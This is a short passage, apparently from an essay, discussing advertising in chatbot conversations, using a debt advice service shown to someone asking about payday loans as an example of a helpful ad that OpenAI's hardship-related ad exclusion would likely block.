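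Some advertisements could still do a lot of good. If someone asks a chatbot about payday loans, an advertisement for a free debt advice service might help them as much as an antidepressant commercial helps a person with untreated depression. OpenAI's rules would probably exclude it, because they keep advertisements out of conversations that reveal serious financial hardship. This protects people in trouble from lenders' advertisements, but the debt advice service then has to rely on the chatbot to mention it unpaid.
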